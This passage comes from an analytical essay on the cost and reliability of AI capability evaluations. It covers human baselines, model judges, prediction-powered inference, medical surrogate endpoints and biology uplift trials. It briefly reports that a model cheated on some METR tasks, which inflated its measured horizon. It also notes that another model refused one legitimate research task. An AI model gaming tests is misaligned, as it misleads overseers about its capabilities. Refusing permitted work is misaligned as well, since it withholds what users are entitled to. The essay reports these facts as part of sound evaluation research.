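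The time human baselines take may become a problem before their price does. Three people can attempt a task at the same time, but hiring a fourth would not make any of them finish sooner. On this trend, by spring 2028 a full-time attempt at a task as long as the horizon would take more than 3.6 months, so the horizon would double before anyone finished. A team could divide up the work, but METR would then be measuring how long the task takes a team rather than one person.

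Failed attempts add to the cost. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, used 807 human attempts. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the shortest tasks, but only 286 of 558 at the others. If half the attempts fail, METR needs about six attempts to get three successful completions, which raises the cost of the $8,100 task to about $16,000.

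The 807 attempts took 2,529 hours, which would cost about $253,000 at $100 an hour. The same number of hours would be enough for three attempts at each of 31 tasks lasting 27 hours, or at each of three tasks lasting 270 hours.

### How METR estimates difficulty

METR reduces this cost by estimating how long some tasks would take people. In the 2025 paper, 148 of the 169 tasks had human baselines, and researchers estimated the times for the other 21. The people who attempted the tasks were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average.

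In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take humans at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. In March, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that long tasks were more likely than shorter ones to have "guesstimated" human times, and that models could already do nearly everything in the collection. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

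For its November report, METR added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer, and others that were more open-ended. Estimates of human times affect the trend less than they affect any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), an independent analyst, tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR had treated the average time of successful attempts as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals for horizons by 14%. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since people who give up would often have needed longer than those who finish. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by about as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Each of these variations changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

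Rough estimates may therefore be good enough for tracking how quickly models improve, but a developer that wants to know whether a model can do a particular week's work has more reason to pay for measured times. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and bias the trend.

Some uncertainty would remain no matter how many people METR hired. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that the time a task takes people is an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2 minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

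Cheating by models can matter even more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some attempts. eWeek (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

Tasks that need judgement are harder still to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new AI evaluations, which its researchers graded. The researchers considered none of them useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Scoring these tasks also takes time that METR's researchers could otherwise spend designing tests.

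### Paying experts to set the score

Some baselines measure how well people do a task instead of how long they take. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 experts for *TasteVal*, a set of eight AI research tasks that test how well a person or model chooses experiments and interprets the results. A separate AI agent wrote the code for everyone. Each attempt could last up to 120 hours and use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

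The experts were also paid for 4 to 16 hours of reading before they began. At $100 an hour, the reading alone would cost between $9,600 and $38,400. That expense is worthwhile if it keeps unprepared experts from making a model look better than it is. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that designing and building each task took another 30 hours on average.

Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best experts to reach the same results, and each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. It made six attempts at each of seven tasks and refused the eighth task, so its 42 attempts together cost about as much as 1.4 expert attempts.

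Jaffe and Sherburn reused the human results in testing 20 models, so they needed only 1.2 expert attempts per model. But once a model beats the best expert, the comparison shows only how quickly it reached the expert's level, not how far it went beyond it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared recent models with Claude Opus 5.0 and converted the result into human terms. This replaces experts with cheaper model runs, but an error in comparing Opus 5.0 with the experts affects every later model measured against it.

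Outsiders also need to know who the experts were. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that reports on chemical and biological tests state how many people were in a baseline, their qualifications and fields, and how the developer recruited them. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a model that beat "experts" beat specialists in the task or scientists from a neighbouring field.

### What graders cost and how far they agree

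Grading is usually cheaper per item than a baseline because reading a piece of work takes less time than producing it. In Anthropic's virology trial, 28 biologists had 16 hours each to write a protocol. At $100 an hour, their time would cost $44,800. If two graders each spent two hours on every protocol at the same rate, grading would cost $11,200, a quarter as much. For a model working alone, grading would take longer than writing, because the model can produce a protocol in minutes and each grader would still need two hours to read it.

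Experts can disagree sharply, as the chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic did. Another expert's rating might show which opinion was unusual, but not whether the experts had asked for different things or had different standards.

Disagreement also makes it harder to tell how good an automated grader is. Suppose that raters give pass or fail verdicts, and that each matches the verdict of a large expert panel 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, two raters agree on

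0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 75%

of items. A machine that always gave the panel's verdict would still match any one rater only 85% of the time. A machine that matches a rater 75% of the time may be as good as a second person.

A developer who only wants an average score usually gets a more precise one by having people grade more outputs than by having more people grade each output. If outputs differ in quality as much as raters differ about the same output, grading 300 outputs once each gives an average with half the variance of grading 100 outputs three times each. Some outputs still need more than one rater to measure disagreement. In a human trial, every extra output also needs another participant.

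### How well models grade

Many developers use an AI model as a judge because it can grade thousands of answers without fatigue. *RPRA* (2026) cites a 2023 result in which single-model judges' scores correlated at about 0.8 with pooled human preferences, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It also lists common biases, including preferences for answers of a certain length, style or position.

Model judges have also done well at grading the reasoning behind forecasts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested one on models' predictions of real events. People graded the reasoning for 170 events without knowing which model had written it or how the judge had scored it. On a five-point scale, their scores differed from the judge's by 0.42 points on average, and more than 94% were within one point.

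A useless judge can come just as close to human scores if most work is of similar quality. Suppose people give 60% of answers a 4, 20% a 3 and 20% a 5. A judge that gives every answer a 4 is wrong by only 0.4 points on average and is always within one point, yet it cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. To show that a judge is useful, researchers need to compare its errors with how much the human scores vary.

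Model judges seem weaker when grading is more subjective. In another of METR's tasks, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Experts may face a similarly open-ended problem when deciding whether a novel attack plan would work, although METR's task did not test that directly.

### Combining human and machine ratings

A developer does not have to choose between people and machines. In prediction-powered inference, a model judge grades every item and people grade a small random sample. The estimate is

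average machine score on all items + average (human score − machine score) on the sample.

For example, suppose a judge grades 10,000 answers and gives them an average of 3.4 out of 5. Experts grade 200 of the same answers, chosen at random, and their scores average 0.3 below the judge's. The corrected estimate is 3.4 − 0.3 = 3.1. Subtracting the gap corrects for the average effect of the judge's biases, such as any leniency or preference for long answers.

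The amount of human work saved depends on how much the differences vary. An average of n independent ratings has a standard error, or typical sampling error, of about

spread ÷ √n,

where the spread is the standard deviation. If the experts' scores have a spread of 1 point, 200 of them alone give a standard error of 1 ÷ √200, or about 0.07. If the differences have a spread of only 0.5, their average has a standard error of about 0.035. Experts working without the judge would need 800 ratings to do as well. Halving the spread makes each human rating do the work of about four, because the required number of ratings depends on the square of the spread. The judge's own average adds a small sampling error, which lowers the gain to about 3.7 if its scores vary as much as the experts'.

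If a half-hour expert rating costs $50, the developer pays experts $10,000 instead of about $37,000 for the same precision. It also pays for the computing needed to run the judge.

The gain disappears with the judge that gives every answer a 4, since the differences then vary exactly as much as the human scores. A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge's scores receive. With the best weight and a very large number of machine scores, each human rating does the work of

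1 ÷ (1 − r²)

ratings, where r is the correlation between human and machine scores on individual items. A correlation of 0.8 gives a gain of about 2.8, and a fourfold gain needs about 0.87. The published 0.8 is for pooled preferences, so the correlation on individual answers could be lower.

If the developer sends experts only the answers that look suspicious, the average difference in the sample doesn't represent all the answers. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces the method to Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) and notes that most of its applications to AI assume researchers choose items without regard to earlier ratings. Newer versions let researchers use earlier ratings to choose what people grade next, and correct for that selection.

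### When the judge is no better than the model

Human raters are hardest to replace when testing the newest models, because a developer may have no better model to use as the judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) cites a theoretical result from "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data", which shows that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of human ratings needed by more than half.

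Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge reaches the right verdict on 90% of answers, whether they are correct or not. Among 1,000 answers, the judge flags 90 of the 100 wrong ones and 90 of the 900 correct ones, so half of its flags are false. Although the judge agrees with experts on 90% of answers, the basic method saves no human ratings, and even with the best weight, each human rating provides only as much information as about 1.6 ratings would without the judge.

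### What human ratings cannot correct

Each new model needs a new sample of human ratings because the judge's error can change between models. Suppose the style of the previous model's answers led the judge to overrate them by 0.3 points, and the style of the new model's answers leads it to overrate them by 0.6. A developer that reuses the old correction will overestimate the new model's quality by 0.3 points, and having the judge grade another million answers will not reveal the mistake. Another 200 human ratings would cost only $10,000, but the same experts have to be available at each release.

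Averages can also hide rare failures, which often matter most for safety. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including one. A judge could screen the other answers, and experts could catch more failures by checking everything it flags. But the experts will probably never see the failures the judge misses.

Human raters and model judges may also miss the same things. If a protocol contains a subtle error that neither notices, both give it a high score and the difference between their scores is zero. Collecting more ratings then makes the developer more confident in a wrong answer.

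Human raters are more likely to make mistakes as models do work that people struggle to check. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. People can still judge a result they could not improve on, since running a program can be much easier than writing one. But if a model judge correctly marks down a flawed plan and the experts miss the flaw, prediction-powered inference treats the judge's score as the error and adjusts it towards the experts' mistake.

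Developers can avoid this problem by measuring results instead of asking for opinions. Jaffe and Sherburn did so in TasteVal, where a program scores the experiments' results. But they chose tasks that were easy to verify and gave quick feedback, which may make models look more capable than they are in ordinary research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it. In biology, measuring the result usually means carrying out the protocol in a laboratory.

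## Whether benchmarks can stand in for human trials

Laboratory protocols take weeks to carry out, so safety teams would save a lot of time if benchmark scores reliably predicted what people could do in the lab. Medical researchers have faced a similar problem for decades. When the outcome they care about is slow or rare, they often measure a surrogate endpoint, which is something quicker or cheaper to measure that they expect to change with the outcome.

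### How a surrogate endpoint shortens a trial

Suppose 2% of a group of patients have a stroke each year and a new drug would reduce this to 1.5%. By the earlier formula for comparing two rates, a one-year trial would need about 10,800 patients per arm. If the drug also lowers blood pressure by 5 points, and patients' readings have a standard deviation of 15, a trial that measures blood pressure instead would need only about 140 per arm and could finish within a few months.

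The short trial is a reliable guide to strokes only if blood pressure captures everything the drug does to the risk. The statistician Ross Prentice stated this condition in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, then

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Once the surrogate is known, also knowing the treatment must not improve the prediction of the outcome. If blood pressure is the surrogate for stroke, two patients with the same blood pressure must have the same risk of stroke, even if only one of them takes the drug. A surrogate can predict the outcome well and still fail this test. If a drug lowered blood pressure but also caused blood clots, patients' readings would improve while their risk of stroke might rise.

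### The heart drugs that passed the test and killed patients

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those with many of these beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs such as encainide and flecainide to suppress the extra beats. The drugs did this well, and many cardiologists assumed they also saved lives.

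The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing that assumption in 1987. Researchers first gave the drugs to every patient and kept only the patients whose extra heartbeats became much rarer. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue a drug that had reduced their extra heartbeats or to take a placebo. The planners had originally chosen a one-sided test, as Active Site later did, because they doubted that the drugs could do harm.

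In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported that over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, until researchers stopped that too in 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine had died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it.

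Extra beats were linked to sudden death, but the drugs could apparently also trigger fatal rhythms. A patient on one of the drugs was therefore in more danger than an untreated patient with equally few extra beats, so Prentice's condition failed. More measurements of extra beats would not have revealed this, because every patient in the comparison had already responded well by that measure.

### A surrogate that worked

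Surgeons can remove many colon cancers, and chemotherapy afterwards lowers the chance that the cancer will return. Researchers testing these treatments traditionally waited five years to see which patients were still alive. *Disease-Free Survival Versus Overall Survival As a Primary End Point for Adjuvant Colon Cancer Studies* (Sargent, Wieand and colleagues, 2005) examined whether researchers could instead count the patients who were alive and free of cancer after three years.

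A pooled analysis of 18 randomised trials with 20,898 patients compared the effect on the three-year endpoint with the effect on five-year survival for each comparison between treatments, and the two matched closely. This is much stronger support for a surrogate than a correlation among patients. In CAST, patients with more extra heartbeats were more likely to die, but reducing the extra beats did not reduce deaths.

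Pooling trials also avoids a practical difficulty with Prentice's condition. To confirm the condition within one trial, researchers would have to show that the treatment has no effect on the outcome beyond its effect on the surrogate, and a single trial can rarely exclude a modest additional effect. With many trials, they can estimate how accurately the surrogate would have predicted each trial's result.

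Even this surrogate needed updating. Its original timing worked because most recurrences came within three years and patients usually died fairly soon afterwards. As treatment for recurrent cancer improved, patients lived longer after a recurrence, and researchers needed more than five years of follow-up to see the same effect on survival.

### What accelerated approval has gained

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company normally has to run another trial to confirm that benefit. Accelerated approval began largely in response to AIDS, and companies now use it mostly for cancer drugs.

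*A 25-Year Experience of US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval* (Beaver, Howie and colleagues, 2018) counted 93 such approvals for cancer up to May 2017. By then, later trials had satisfied the FDA in 51 cases, after a median of 3.4 years. Patients could therefore use those drugs several years earlier than if the FDA had waited for those trials. Another 37 approvals were still unresolved, and five had been withdrawn.

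However, drugs sometimes satisfied the FDA without being shown to help patients live longer or feel better. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017 for at least five years. The FDA converted 29 of them to regular approval, but only 20 of the 46 had shown longer survival or better quality of life in a confirmatory trial. Some of the rest may help patients in ways the trials missed. Accelerated approval has saved time, but it has probably saved much less money because companies still have to pay for the confirmatory trials.

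### Why a slightly better test can beat a much bigger one

Drug companies also rely on substitutes much earlier, when they test compounds on cells or animals to decide which ones to try in people. A test's predictive validity is the correlation between its results and the results in patients. In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley argue that raising this correlation by 0.1 can be worth as much as screening ten or even a hundred times as many compounds.

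A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose a company tests N compounds and develops the one with the highest score. If scores and true quality both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the chosen compound's expected quality is

r × m(N),

where m(N) is the expected highest score among N compounds. Both m(N) and the result are in standard deviations above the average.

| Compounds tested | Expected highest score | Expected quality if r = 0.4 | Expected quality if r = 0.5 |
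|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.54 | 1.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.95 | 2.43 |

Testing 10,000 compounds with the better test works about as well as testing a million with the worse one. The highest score rises more and more slowly as the company adds compounds, while the result improves in proportion to the test's correlation. The better test has less of an advantage when the company starts with few compounds. Going from 100 to 10,000 compounds with the worse test helps more than switching to the better test while testing only 100.

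Lubroth asked Scannell about the hundredfold claim, and Scannell said it was generally right. Scannell has never met anyone in the industry who prefers a bad test to a good one, but thinks many people still don't realise how much a small improvement is worth.

These numbers don't carry over directly, because an AI developer usually wants to assess one model, not choose the best of a million candidates. The closest equivalent to screening more compounds is asking more benchmark questions, which reduces the random error in a score but doesn't correct a mismatch between the questions and real work.

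Suppose that models' scores on some kind of question, if measured without error, would correlate at 0.5 with uplift, which is how much the models help novices. A benchmark of such questions has a reliability of 0.9, meaning that 90% of the variation in its scores reflects real differences between models. Its correlation with uplift is then 0.5 × √0.9, or about 0.47. Ten times as many questions would raise this to just under 0.50. A benchmark of the original length with more realistic questions, whose error-free scores would correlate at 0.6 with uplift, would reach 0.57.

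### Benchmark scores against the laboratory result

Developers relied heavily on benchmarks in 2025. By Epoch AI's count, they made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. One of the most respected was the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions were written to cover practical know-how that is hard to find online.

OpenAI's o3, the model that outscored 94% of virologists on that test, was available to the AI arm of Active Site's laboratory trial, but that arm did no better than the internet arm on the core tasks. The contrast is sharpest for DNA assembly, the only one of the five tasks on which the AI arm had a lower success rate than the internet arm. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the researchers selected models partly for their scores on Cloning Scenarios, a benchmark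 about assembling DNA.

The trial shows that a model could beat most experts on a written test without greatly improving novices' success. It doesn't show that benchmark scores are useless, because it doesn't rule out modest uplift.

In Prentice's terms, S is a model's benchmark score, T is a novice's success in the laboratory and Z is the model the novice uses. Under his criterion, two models with the same score should help novices equally. That could easily be false if one model handles vague questions better or detects when a user has misunderstood an instruction.

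Newer benchmarks are designed to be closer to real work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data, which are often more ambiguous than the polished images in scientific papers. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan DNA assembly, but states that it does not directly measure whether they improve results in the lab. It gives each model a single request, whereas a scientist using the model could ask follow-up questions and report what went wrong.

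Old benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks are no longer informative and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks. If every new model gets nearly full marks, the score can't predict which would help a novice most, even if it once could.

### What the forecasters expected

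Asking experts to predict a trial's result would be another cheap substitute for running it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before the results were in, they estimated how many novices would complete all three core tasks:

| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
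|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Everyone, median | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists made the largest errors, mainly because they greatly overestimated how well novices would do in general. They expected AI to raise the success rate by only about a third, close to the trial team's later but very uncertain estimate of a 1.32-fold increase for the core tasks. The survey included only 17 virologists, so it provides little evidence about virologists as a whole, but the results suggest that people who know laboratory work well may struggle to judge how hard it is for a beginner.

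The survey also covered what the trial meant for public safety. A laboratory trial is itself a surrogate for what people ultimately care about, which is whether someone causes an outbreak. At first, the median forecaster put the probability of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, counting accidents as well as attacks. Sixty-five of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

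Forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. This fivefold uplift in the laboratory roughly doubled their median estimate of the risk, to 0.7%. They evidently saw the trial as relevant but far from decisive. No one can check the link between laboratory results and real-world risk against a series of real outbreaks, the way cancer researchers checked three-year results against survival.

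In the follow-up survey, the median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, because the original ones were too high and people who learn that they overestimated something may overcorrect.

### Whether a model's solo score limits a novice

A novice who knows nothing about virology would seem unable to improve on a model's answers. If so, a developer could test the model alone and treat its score as an upper limit on how well a novice could do with its help. A low score would then be strongly reassuring, and no human trial would be needed.

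*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, is the best test of this so far. It compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten people without a science background alternated between the two conditions, while 47 with a technical background mostly did one coding task each. The hardest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

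AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 times appears to be an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts with internet access but no AI scored 22.2%. This comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

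The exception was a long virology task, on which novices with AI did no better than those without. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the paper describing the underlying method, so there was less for AI to find. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result harder to trust.

On most tests, the models did better alone than novices did with their help:

| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
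|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |

This may be partly because people trusted the models too little. Most tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. This fits Anthropic's virology trial, in which Mythos Preview alone wrote protocols about as good as those of biologists who used it.

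However, on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, novices with AI beat even the best model by almost seven percentage points, so the best model's score is not a strict limit on theirs. The novices could search the web and consult several models, whereas the models had to answer in one attempt. Suppose two models each answer 40 of 100 questions correctly, 20 of them the same. Someone who copies one model gets 40 right, while someone who can always tell which model to believe gets 60. Even a novice may sometimes be able to tell by checking a claim online.

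The counterexample is less reliable because some participants found exam questions posted online in full. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on that test early for this reason. If a few people saw the answers, their scores would be too high.

A model's score when working alone is a useful guide to how well a novice would do with its help on written tasks, especially if the model had the same tools and time as the novice would. But a novice using the model may still score higher, so a developer that relies on a low score should leave some margin for what people can add. The score is a weaker guide to laboratory work, because a chatbot can't grow cells by itself and a person given poor advice can still succeed by watching a video.

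### What old transcripts can show

Researchers can also learn more from a human trial after it ends. In November 2026, RAND and SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, published a reanalysis of conversations and laboratory notebooks from the Active Site trial. Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to know whether participants had failed at DNA assembly because they lacked hands-on skill or because they got bad advice.

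The original coding pointed to hands-on skill. Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those seemed to have requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, of which the correct ones were only a subset. Their notebooks showed what they had actually used in their last attempt:

| Participants in the AI arm | Number |
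|---|---|
| Assigned to the arm | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right pieces and method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

More than half of those who requested materials therefore could not have succeeded in their last attempt, however skilled they were with their hands. Choosing the pieces and the method takes no laboratory skill, and the models often gave wrong advice about it. Some of the 31 failures may not have been caused by bad advice, since participants could ignore good advice or ask poor questions. Of the 29 who chose correctly, 41% succeeded.

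If all 60 had made the right choices and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That would have put the AI arm's success rate for DNA assembly at about 32%, compared with 18% in the internet arm. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the people who made the right choices may also have been better in the laboratory. Better advice on this one task would also have had a limited effect on the main result, because only 14 people in the AI arm produced a virus. At most 18% could have finished all three core tasks without further help on the others, though that would still have been almost three times the internet arm's rate for all three.

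Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models recommend the correct pieces and method. They also found that the mid-2025 models handled poorly written questions much less well, which supports the trial team's suggestion that novices got less out of the models because they didn't know what to ask.

Reusing the conversations is cheap. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that people in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day. At that rate, 77 people would send about 69,000 prompts over 39 sessions. If each answer cost five cents, a developer could put all of them to a new model for about $3,500, although grading the answers would cost more. The prompts are also real questions from novices, which expert-written benchmarks lack.

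But a replay is reliable only up to the point where the new model's answer changes what the participant would do. Suppose the old model recommended the wrong materials and the participant spent the next week asking why the experiment had failed. With better advice, the participant might have finished the task, made a different mistake at the next step, or ignored the advice. The old transcript contains none of these conversations, and an AI system that simulated them would have to guess how a confused beginner behaves.

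### How many trials validation would need

Validating a benchmark the way cancer researchers validated their surrogate would require several human trials of models with different scores, to check whether higher-scoring models produced more uplift. The number of trials matters as well as the number of participants, because each trial's comparison between models provides only one data point on how scores relate to uplift, and a line with any slope can pass through a single point.

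Suppose researchers run several trials, each as expensive as Active Site's, and find a correlation of 0.9 between benchmark scores and uplift. The usual approximation gives these 95% confidence intervals for the true correlation:

| Trials | Confidence interval | Cost at $1.9 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 | $9.5 million |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 | $19 million |
| 18 | 0.75 to 0.96 | $34 million |

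Five trials would hardly be enough to distinguish an excellent benchmark from a nearly useless one. Ten would cost about as much as the median pivotal trial of one drug, which the AI industry seems large enough to afford. But the intervals are valid only if each trial measures uplift precisely, and trials the size of Active Site's don't. Random error in the trials would also make a good benchmark look worse than it is.

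So far there has been one large laboratory trial of AI in biology. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or lasted only a short time. Zhang and colleagues measured answers to questions, which is closer to a benchmark than to laboratory work. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare large trial in cybersecurity, with 157 participants, but it can't validate a biology benchmark.

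If trials are run years apart, benchmark scores and novices' skill with AI may both rise in the meantime, and the two will then be correlated even if the benchmark measures nothing useful. Researchers would need to compare models with different scores in the same period, or repeat trials regularly to check that the relationship still holds.

It isn't obvious who would pay to validate benchmarks against human trials. Scannell told Lubroth that drug development has a similar problem. A company that invests in a better disease model may reveal a promising target to competitors, who can then pursue it without sharing the cost. Academics gain little from spending years on the tedious work of checking whether an existing model predicts anything. An AI developer that paid for ten trials to validate a public benchmark would likewise give its competitors the same benefit for free.

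An unvalidated benchmark can still justify caution. CAST's surrogate made dangerous drugs look beneficial, whereas the biology benchmarks of 2025 seem to have made models look more helpful to novices than they were. A developer that overestimates the risk may add safeguards too early and inconvenience legitimate researchers, but one that underestimates it could release a model that helps someone cause an outbreak. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not clearly rule out the risk. Epoch AI thought this was largely justified, even though it did not consider the existing tests strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make bioweapons.

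## Trial designs that get more from each participant

Researchers will have to keep running human trials until they have validated benchmarks against them. Medical researchers have developed trial designs that need fewer patients, test several treatments at once or make each patient much cheaper to study. These designs may save less in AI testing, because most of the money for Active Site's laboratory trial probably went on preparation rather than participants.

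### Stopping a trial early

In a group-sequential trial, researchers schedule one or more early looks at the results and stop if the answer is already clear. They can't run the usual 5% significance test at each look, because every extra test gives a useless drug another chance to pass. Its chance of passing at least once is 5% with one test, 8% with two (halfway through and at the end), and 14% with five evenly spaced looks. Unplanned looks are worse, because a team that keeps checking until it likes the result has no fixed number of looks to correct for.

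To keep the overall risk at 5%, researchers set a stricter threshold for each look, known as a stopping boundary. Two boundaries from the 1970s are still standard. Stuart Pocock's uses the same threshold every time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's demands very strong evidence early on, which leaves the final threshold close to 5%. For a trial with 80% power and one early look at the halfway point, they compare as follows:

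| Design | Threshold halfway | Threshold at the end | Maximum size | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early look | None | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Pocock | 2.9% | 2.9% | 111% | 85% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.5% | 4.8% | 101% | 90% |

With five looks, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary saves 18% on average. The averages assume that the treatment works as well as the planners expected. If it does nothing, neither boundary saves anything. Many trials therefore also have a futility rule, which stops them when a significant result has become unlikely.

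Trials that stop early tend to exaggerate the benefit, because they stop when the data happen to look extreme. In the earlier example, a trial with 78 people per arm could detect a rise in novices' success from 6% to 21%. With the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, it would stop at 39 people per arm only if the gap were about 21 percentage points or more, so stopping early would always overstate the true gap of 15 points. Bassler and colleagues found a large exaggeration in 2010 when they compared 91 medical trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 similar trials that hadn't. On average, a treatment that reduced a risk by 20% in the completed trials would have seemed to reduce it by about 43% in those that stopped early.

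Group-sequential designs are worth using when each patient costs $41,000, but they save less in a laboratory uplift trial. In a trial of 156 people, needing 10% fewer participants means recruiting about 15 fewer people. At the $3,100 per person assumed earlier, that would save $47,000, or 2.5% of what Active Site spent.

Even that saving would require a slower trial. Active Site's participants all worked during the same eight weeks, so an early look couldn't have spared anyone from taking part. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft of an international guideline, warns that such designs may be unsuitable when people enrol quickly compared with the time it takes to measure the outcome. Active Site could have run the trial in two eight-week rounds, but with the O'Brien–Fleming boundary it would have had only about a 21% chance of skipping the second, even if AI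 had helped as much as in the example. Early looks suit studies in which people arrive gradually and finish quickly, such as METR's eight-hour comparison of two models.

### Changing a trial partway through

Early stopping is the simplest kind of adaptive design, in which researchers use the data collected so far to change a trial in ways they planned beforehand. They can also change the trial's size, drop treatments or concentrate on the people who seem to benefit most.

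Adjusting the trial's size partway through might have helped Active Site more than stopping early. Its planners expected about 30% of participants across both arms to complete the core tasks, but only 6% did. In a first round of 40 people, they would have expected 12 successes and probably seen two or three. They could have noticed the shortfall without knowing which participants had AI, and then enrolled more people or treated the first round as a pilot and redesigned the tasks.

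It is safer to choose the final sample size without comparing the arms. If researchers choose it after seeing how large the effect looks, and then analyse the data in the ordinary way, they can more than double the rate of false positives, according to the FDA draft. Special methods correct for this, but they take more planning.

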